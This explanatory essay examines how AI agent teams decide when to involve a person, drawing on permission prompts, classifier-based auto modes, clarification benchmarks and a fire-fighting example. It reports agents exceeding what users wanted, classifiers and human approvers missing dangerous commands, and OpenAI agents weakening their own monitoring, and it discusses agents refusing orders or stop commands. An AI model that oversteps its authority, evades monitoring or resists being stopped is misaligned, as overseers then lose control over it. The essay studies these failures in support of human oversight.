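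These rules amount to A for the actions on the list and H for the rest. They sort actions by type and don't take into account whether the person would make a better decision or how long she will take. Once an agent has asked her, it waits until she answers.

In a Claude Code team, every teammate's permission prompts appear in the lead's session, but the person has to answer them herself because the lead cannot approve them. This is AH, because each agent goes as far as its own permissions allow and then turns to the same person, like the 20 fire engines under one commander. Anthropic acknowledges that the prompts can be a nuisance and advises users to approve common operations before the team starts. That moves some decisions from H to A, but the user chooses them in advance, so the choice cannot depend on what she is doing when a prompt would have appeared.

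If a teammate has to plan before it starts, it sends the plan to the lead's session, and the software approves it immediately without the lead or the person reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the permission prompts.

People seem to examine plans much more closely than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. A team that approves its own plans therefore skips the step where people object most often.

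### Do people read the prompts?

Most of the proposed actions were probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

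The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, barely more than the classifier alone.

Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Since they approved more than four out of five even early on, showing people fewer prompts might not be enough to make them good reviewers.

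The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own database is at stake. The comparison also omits harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The real classifier's 89 percent therefore means little without its rate of false alarms, which Anthropic measured separately.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have had different tasks. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts lead people to approve without thinking, but points out that the classifier still let through 11 percent of the dangerous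 commands in the controlled study.

In a quarter of interactive sessions, users had already switched off permission checks at the start. This changes the strategy from AH to A for every action, so the agent acts without asking for permission.

### A classifier between the agent and the person

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for its individual and Team subscribers that August. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read information and those the user has specifically allowed run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review and undo them. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate language model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

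The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If this check would block the action, the classifier reasons through the case before making a final decision. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the second step reduced this to 0.4 percent.

The second look also made the system less strict. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the quick check missed 6.6 percent and the full process missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

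In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. If the classifier could identify these cases, asking the user a short question would probably be worth the interruption, because she knows what she agreed to.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The person becomes involved after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the session instead. The sequence is again AH, with a second agent checking the first before the person is involved. The handover depends on the number of refusals, whereas in Friday, the office assistant, it depended on time.

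Codex has a similar mode. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer agent, which approved them | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
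| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, someone would have been interrupted for each of the 720 actions outside the sandbox. At ten seconds per check, that would be two hours of work. With the reviewer agent, the person gets three questions and can spend several minutes on each.

The reviewer is a separate agent because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle. OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that only the reviewer changes, while the main agent keeps the same sandbox and limits. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

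Anthropic's classifier also checks handoffs between agents. An instruction from the lead looks the same to a subagent as one from the user, so when the lead delegates a task, the classifier checks whether the user wanted it done. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did and warns the lead if something looks wrong. Among teammates, a person's approval counts only if the person gives it directly, not if an agent relays it.

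These checks help preserve the person's authority across a team, but they apply to one action or message at a time and don't determine how many questions the team as a whole should send her.

### A lead agent that asks for the team

Microsoft's *Magentic-UI*, a research prototype from 2025, comes closest to A_T H. Its lead, the Orchestrator, directs agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The Orchestrator's list of team members includes the user alongside the agents, with a description of what each can do. After each round of work, the Orchestrator checks whether the current step of the plan is complete and chooses who acts next.

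The user's description includes the rule for involving her. Under this rule, the Orchestrator should do its best with the other agents before asking her for help, and turn to her if it is stuck or needs the task clarified. Developers can change how often the team asks by rewriting a few sentences. The researchers chose their wording by testing the system informally. They explain that, unlike in learning to defer, they had no record of the right moments to ask for the software to learn from.

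Magentic-UI handles risky actions separately. Developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The user must approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file. A language model decides whether possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, need her approval. Actions that are never irreversible run without approval. Magentic-UI therefore uses A_T H for difficult steps but sends some actions straight to H, however confident the agents are.

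The researchers tested the value of involving a user by having a language model simulate one. The test used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, calculations and reading files.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the team asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a simulated user built on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
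| With a simulated user who had notes on how to solve the task | 51.9% | 10% |

Asking for help cannot explain most of the gain in the last row. The team asked on only 10 percent of the questions, so its requests could have added at most 10 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. The simulated user also commented on each plan before the work began and supplied the final answer on the 18 percent of questions for which the team produced none. The result supports involving a knowledgeable user, but much of the user's contribution came at the beginning and end of the work.

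In a separate study, 12 people used Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza. They wanted to approve payments, but half thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval. Several wanted the system to ask more questions when a request was vague, and two preferred to get several questions at once. A lead agent is well placed to group questions because it sees all the subagents' work, although the paper doesn't describe Magentic-UI's lead doing so.

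### Training agents to ask

All these mechanisms depend on some agent recognising that it needs a person. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each, such as how long a "quick" pit stop lasts. Most of the gaps became apparent only after an agent started work. The agent could use a tool to ask a simulated person, who answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps.

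The table compares how often a model solved a task at least once in three attempts when it had all the facts and when it had to ask for the missing ones.

| Model | Database, all facts | Database, must ask | Programming, all facts | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
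| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The fall is steep partly because an agent had to find every gap. If it has a 60 percent chance of noticing each of four gaps, it will notice all four only 13 percent of the time. The researchers also kept only tasks that models could hardly ever solve without asking, so the benchmark exaggerates how much asking matters in ordinary work. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

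The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude sometimes noticed but submitted its work anyway. On database tasks, Gemini found more gaps than the GPT models did, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each useful question and lost 0.1 for each useless or repeated one, and it received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Ignoring the final reward, a question is worth asking if its chance of being useful is above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25 percent. This is the same threshold rule that Horvitz gave for LookOut in 1999. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

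Asking more questions does not always help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to question the user once, before a programming agent starts fixing a software bug. Training rewarded questions that the user could answer, that concerned information likely to affect success, and that did not repeat each other or anything the user had already said. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete bug reports, taking the answers to its questions from the complete versions.

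| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 0 | 41.6% |

The gap between CLARITI and GPT-5 is only three faults, which could easily be chance, but CLARITI asked about 40 percent fewer questions. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the model still asked 2.5 questions on average, but the agent fixed only 24.4 percent of the faults. Asking people for things they don't know takes up their time and brings almost no benefit.

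Other work suggests that telling a model to ask when unsure is not enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models relying on instructions alone either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They instead trained a model by rewarding each question according to how much the answer raised the probability of the correct solution. *CLEAT* (2026) also trains agents to judge what a question is worth. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in about 84 percent of all cases.

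Some untrained models ask unnecessary questions, while others ask too few. According to *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 percent of the runs in which it asked anything, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little. The value of an answer also depends on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that supplying the information agents request would raise their success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is unclear and by 8.1 points when background information is unclear.

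### How people's habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.) According to Anthropic, people who approve each action have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run watch it and step in when something goes wrong. In human-control terms, users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" as they gain experience.

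The study compared different groups of people, so experience may not be the only cause. Its approval data covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent), and only 11 percent of its stops were to request approval. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent). A well-timed question might have prevented some of these interruptions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

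People were less involved in harder work. When agents that other companies had built on Claude worked on the simplest tasks, 87 percent of their actions showed some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex tasks. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it impractical for a person to approve each step.

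### Waiting and the person's workload

None of these mechanisms, as their makers describe them, estimates how long the person will take to answer or what the team loses while it waits.

| Mechanism | Notation | What brings the person in | How it treats her time | What it decides for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A or H, and AH among teammates | The type of action | Not considered | Each action |
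| Classifier or reviewer agent | AH | Repeated refusals | Fewer interruptions, with no measure of her workload | Each action or handoff |
| Magentic-UI's lead agent | A_T H, with H for risky actions | The other agents fail | An instruction to ask only when necessary | The team, one step at a time |
| Trained question-asking | A or H | The agent judges that information is missing | In some methods, a fixed penalty for useless questions | One agent |

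This matters less for programming than for a fire if an unanswered question wastes about the same amount of work each minute, because the agent can then keep waiting. But in a team, the loss per minute can grow. Suppose the subagent changing the shop's database needs approval, and two others can work on something else for ten minutes. If the owner answers within that time, only one agent has been idle. After that, all three are idle, and the loss per minute triples. A team that tracked this would put the database question first, whereas fixed rules treat it like any other prompt.

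Several teams can overload one person, just as several agents can. Magentic-UI creates a separate team for each of the user's tasks and shows a red dot beside any task that needs the user's attention. In the study with 12 people, some who returned to a task found it hard to work out what had happened. Three Orchestrators that each follow A_T H may all need the user at once, and the paper describes no way for them to agree on which should wait.

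Wang and colleagues' method for scheduling several agents' questions to one person could help here, but it requires knowing how long that person takes to answer. Anthropic measured how long Claude works before stopping and why it stops, but its study doesn't report how long people then take to reply.

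## Who should have the authority to leave people out?

Even if a team correctly predicts that it will save more buildings without its commander, someone must decide whether it may leave her out. The agents could decide this themselves. The fire department could give them permission in advance, under set conditions, and keep the right to withdraw it. Or the department could reserve some decisions for people, however well the agents perform.

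Somebody has to decide before the fire who has the authority to leave people out, because asking an overloaded commander for permission to act without her gives her one more question to answer.

### Letting the team choose

Schurr and colleagues want the agents to choose the strategy, because fires keep spreading while an overloaded commander works through her tasks. In an experiment with DEFACTO, ten fire engines did better alone than with two of the three volunteers. A team that needed those volunteers to give up control first would have lost buildings while waiting.

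People who work with robots may not object to being left out of some decisions. In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz studied a task that people performed with a robot that could make decisions and act on them independently. People accepted this autonomy when it served the team's interest. But accepting a robot's choices in an experiment is much weaker than authorising them in a real emergency, and the residents of a burning street usually haven't agreed to let robots make decisions that affect them.

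Letting the team decide whether to leave people out is easiest to justify for frequent decisions that are easy to reverse, such as which of two nearby engines goes to a small fire. It is harder to justify for major decisions, but under the expected-utility model the agents can end up making those too. A fire team that planned like Friday, the office assistant, might leave the commander out of a decision about a burning hospital because the decision was urgent.

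### Limits that people set beforehand

Other researchers would let the agents act alone only within arrangements that people have made in advance. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) argue for this in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* because stress under time pressure narrows attention, impairs memory and makes people stick to their first choice. The stress can begin before the deadline, because people anticipate the pressure. Experts often have reliable rules of thumb for such moments, but an emergency is still a bad time to decide who should be in charge of what.

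They therefore recommend planning when people should supervise, intervene or take over, especially for ethically sensitive or high-impact decisions. In their view, meaningful human control depends on who makes a decision, when they make it and how long they have to think. A commander who learns ten seconds before the deadline that she must choose between two hospitals has the authority to decide but very little control. A plan could require the agents to raise the question while the fire is still several streets away.

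The people and agents can also make a work agreement that sets out how much the agents tell people and how much they may do alone as circumstances change. For example, an agreement might let the agents assign engines to house fires without asking whenever more than ten questions are waiting for the commander. The agents could never take an engine away from the hospital, and the permission would end when the commander revoked it or fewer than five questions were waiting.

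If an agreement lets the agents act alone when ten questions are waiting, anyone can check afterwards whether that condition was met. If the agreement instead let them act alone "when asking has a lower expected value", only the agents could tell, because the condition would depend on their own estimates.

Neerincx and colleagues also treat urgency differently from the expected-utility model. They recommend giving people time-critical tasks immediately and leaving routine ones to the agents. The two approaches can work together, because handing routine work to the agents makes the person faster at everything else. Sixty questions an hour would overwhelm the commander, but if the agents handled 50 routine ones, the other ten would take her only 40 minutes.

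The evidence for the recommendations is indirect. Neerincx and colleagues derived them from published research and two workshops, one with 21 international experts. They cite an earlier study in which adaptive autonomy significantly improved efficiency in a real command-and-control setting, but they did not test their own guidelines on a team.

Limits also fail if agents interpret them too loosely. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents, disclosed by OpenAI in October 2026, in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of AI agents. Nobody had given that permission. An agreement should therefore specify who can change it and what counts as permission. Enforcing it outside the agents, as Bradshaw and colleagues do with policies, would protect it better than relying on the agents to interpret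 it correctly.

### Decisions reserved for people

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for a firmer limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", which could let a system override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also from 2025, likewise opposes full autonomy.

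Mitchell and colleagues rank AI agents on five levels of autonomy. At the second-highest level, people decide which functions exist, and the system chooses which to use, when and how. At the highest, the system creates and runs new code, and the researchers list it as the only party in control. They also consider how rising autonomy affects 14 values. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow, while both benefits and risks can grow for efficiency and assistance to users. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms.

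Their evidence comes from earlier research, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. It identifies many ways autonomy can do harm, but it doesn't measure how often the harms occur or what people would lose by giving up its benefits.

They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This supports keeping a person involved if she has independent information and time to use it. A fire commander whose map shows only what the agents report would be much less likely to catch their mistakes.

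According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy believe it could teach us about human intelligence and compensate for human error and irrationality. Some also expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous, and think it could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system. This doesn't fully answer the point about human error, because a person who makes worse decisions than the agents does harm by staying involved. But that person can keep the power to stop the agents without taking part in every decision.

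The disagreement about fire teams may therefore be smaller than it looks. Agents that assign every engine, but only within one district and with a working stop button, are not fully autonomous under the definition that mentions "predefined constraints". The choice of definition matters more for programming agents. The five-level scale puts any system that creates and executes new code at the top level, which would include many programming agents already in use. If full autonomy also requires the code to go beyond set constraints, an agent confined to a sandbox is not fully autonomous.

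Mitchell and colleagues argue mainly from risk, so better evidence of safety could weaken their case. Schurr and colleagues accept moral and political reasons for keeping some decisions human, and those reasons don't depend on how well the software performs. For example, a firefighter who may die in a burning building has a claim to decide whether to enter it, even if software predicts the outcome better.

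Reserving a decision for a person can lead to a worse result. If the agents' decision is worth 9 points, the person's is worth 8 and waiting for her loses 1, reserving the decision loses 2 points each time. Someone who holds this position accepts the loss, which is a reason to keep the list of reserved decisions short. The plan also has to cover what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the firefighter's radio fails, the decision could pass to the officer beside her instead of returning to the software.

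### When agents may refuse an order

Agents also leave a person out when they refuse her order. RIAACT's agents can object to an order but cannot refuse it. In *Asimovian Multiagents*, Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2007) considered a stronger safeguard, taken from Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots.

Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. If a commander orders a crewed engine onto a bridge without knowing it has collapsed, the first law gives the engine's agent grounds to refuse.

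Asimov wrote about one robot and one person, and his laws of robotics are harder to apply to a team. Two orders might each be harmless alone but together leave a hospital without a fire engine. An agent that knows about only one of the orders has no reason to refuse it.

The designer also has to define harm. If losing a building counts, the agents could refuse any order they expect to save fewer buildings, and the duty to obey would mean very little. If only injury to people counts, they would have to obey an order that lets an empty warehouse burn.

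*Asimovian Multiagents* concentrates on uncertainty. Neither people nor agents know everything about the situation, so the agents have to recognise when they are too uncertain to apply the laws, and then resolve that uncertainty. Checking a doubtful fact can be better than obeying or refusing immediately.

Suppose, as an invented example, that crossing the bridge injures five people if it is down and nobody if it is sound. A detour through the tunnel delays the engine by four minutes, which injures one hospital patient on average. Checking the bridge first delays the engine by one minute, which injures 0.25 patients on average. If the check shows that the bridge is down, the engine takes the tunnel.

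| Chance that the bridge is down | Obey | Refuse and take the tunnel | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 injuries | 1 injury | 0.30 injuries |
| 50% | 2.5 injuries | 1 injury | 0.75 injuries |
| 90% | 4.5 injuries | 1 injury | 1.15 injuries |

The agent should obey if the chance is below about 6 percent, refuse if it is above 75 percent, and otherwise check. This calculation departs from a strict reading of Asimov's first law, because every option might injure someone.

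Orders to stop need a separate rule. Under the clause about inaction, an agent could refuse to stop because a fire would then spread and hurt people. A team that is wrong about the danger could then keep going when a person most needs to stop it. A safer rule would let agents decline an order to do something harmful but require them to obey an order to stop as soon as they can do so safely. Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes a similar distinction.

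A refusal also leaves a decision for someone else to make. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) describes alternative laws by the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods. These laws hold the people who deploy robots responsible and call for smooth transfers of control. In the bridge example, the agent should immediately tell the commander why it has stopped and offer her the tunnel.

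### The team that overrates itself

An agent team that decides when to leave a person out has to estimate how good its own decisions are, as well as the person's. If it overrates its own, it may stop asking and never discover the mistake.

Suppose the team's decisions are really worth 6 points, the person's are worth 8, and waiting for her loses 1 point. The team correctly estimates the value of her decisions and the loss from waiting, but it rates its own decisions at 7.5.

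| Option | True value | Team's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 6 | 7.5 |
| Ask the person | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 1 = 7 |

The team stops asking because it expects 7.5 points per decision from acting alone. It actually gets 6, which is 1 point less than it would get by asking, so it loses 500 points over 500 decisions. It also no longer receives the answers that could show it that the person decides better.

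In principle, the team could notice that its results average 6 instead of 7.5. But if it evaluates its decisions with the same model it used to make them, it may repeat the error. A team whose model underestimates how fast fire spreads through old buildings could send the engines to the wrong street, then attribute the losses to wind.

The opposite error, in which the team underrates its own decisions, is easier to correct. Suppose its decisions are worth 7.5 but it rates them at 6. It asks the person and loses half a point each time, but it can compare her answers with its own and learn that it needs less help. A team that wrongly acts alone doesn't get her answers to compare, so its error tends to last.

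Misjudging the person or the delay can have the same effect. If the team knows the quality of its own decisions but rates hers at 6.5, it expects only 5.5 points from asking. If it knows the quality of both its decisions and hers but overestimates the loss from waiting at 2.5 points, it again expects 5.5. In either case it acts alone and scores one point less per decision than it would by asking.

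### Random consultation and outside measurement

A simple remedy is to make the team consult the person on some randomly chosen decisions, even when it expects to do better alone. The department can then compare the average results with and without her. Because the two groups of decisions otherwise differ only by chance, it doesn't have to guess what would have happened if she had made a particular decision.

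To help decide how often the team should consult her, the table shows roughly how many decisions it would take to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point advantage from asking, and how much the team would lose in the meantime. It assumes that the results of individual decisions have a standard deviation of 4 points, which is an invented figure. The last column also assumes that the team's decisions are really worth 7.5.

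| Share of decisions sent to the person | Consultations needed | Total decisions | Loss if asking is better by 1 point | Loss if acting alone is better by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 132 | 2,640 | 2,508 | 66 |
| 20% | 157 | 784 | 627 | 78 |
| 50% | 251 | 502 | 251 | 126 |

Occasional checks let an overconfident team do damage for a long time. Sending half the decisions to the person instead of 5 percent loses 60 more points if the team judged its own ability correctly, but saves more than 2,200 if it was wrong. A department would do better to consult people often when a team is new and less often once it has evidence that the team judges itself accurately.

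A commander may be too busy during real fires for so many consultations, so the department would have to run much of the comparison in exercises. One assignment also affects the next, since an engine sent to one fire is unavailable for another. To keep the comparison fair, the department might have to randomise whole incidents instead of single decisions, which would take longer.

Someone other than the team should choose the random cases and score the results, because otherwise the same faulty estimates could influence both. The department could count the buildings lost, or have experienced officers judge decisions without knowing who made them. Mitchell and colleagues similarly call for methods to verify that agents stay within their intended limits and cannot override human constraints.

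Outside measurements describe past fires, so they may not apply if the team faces something new. The department could use them to limit the agents' authority and let the agents use their own estimates within those limits. It could also require a safety margin, such as letting the team act alone only if it expects to do at least 1 point better than it would by asking. In the illustration, the overconfident team expected an advantage of only 0.5 points, so it would have asked. However, the margin would also make a team ask unnecessarily when it really would do slightly better alone.

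### When people lose the ability to take over

A person who decides well at first may get worse after months of watching agents do the work. Hussein and colleagues warned that operators can lose both their skills and their awareness of the situation. Experiments support the second concern. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide without it. Awareness suffered most under full automation and less when people kept some control.

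More recent evidence on skills comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to detect growths. Doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

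Loss of readiness can also spoil a test of whether the team should consult people. In the earlier illustration, the commander's decisions are worth 8 points and the team's are worth 6. Suppose that after months without being consulted, her decisions are worth only 6.5. Asking her is now worth 5.5, so a randomized comparison correctly shows that the team does better alone. But her decisions got worse because she was left out, and if she had stayed in practice, asking her would still be worthwhile.

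A department that wants people to be able to take back control therefore has to keep them in practice. Neerincx and colleagues recommend training with realistic scenarios, as well as briefings and short meetings during the work. The commander could also regularly handle some real fires herself. If the agents do half a point better than she does and she decides one fire in ten, the average loss is 0.05 points per decision. That loss may be worth accepting if it keeps her ready to take over when the agents fail.

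Even a well-practiced commander needs to find out where the engines are if she has been watching something else. The agents should tell her before they hand over control, and a plan that lets her take over at any moment should allow time for her to absorb the information.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, but the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, detect problems, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

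A fire team could therefore assign its own engines lawfully if a person could still overrule or stop it. DEFACTO's default strategy would probably not meet this condition, because the commander could watch the engines but could not redirect them. A formal right to intervene may not be enough either. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers could reject dangerous commands but approved most of them.

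The Act does reserve one kind of decision for people. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

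According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. Annex III includes systems that dispatch firefighters and other emergency services, so software that assigned real fire engines would probably be subject to the rules from the earlier date.

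The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, once before development and again before use. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from this review, including those that protect crewed bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The department has accepted the argument that a person can be too slow, but only for the kinds of systems it chose in advance.
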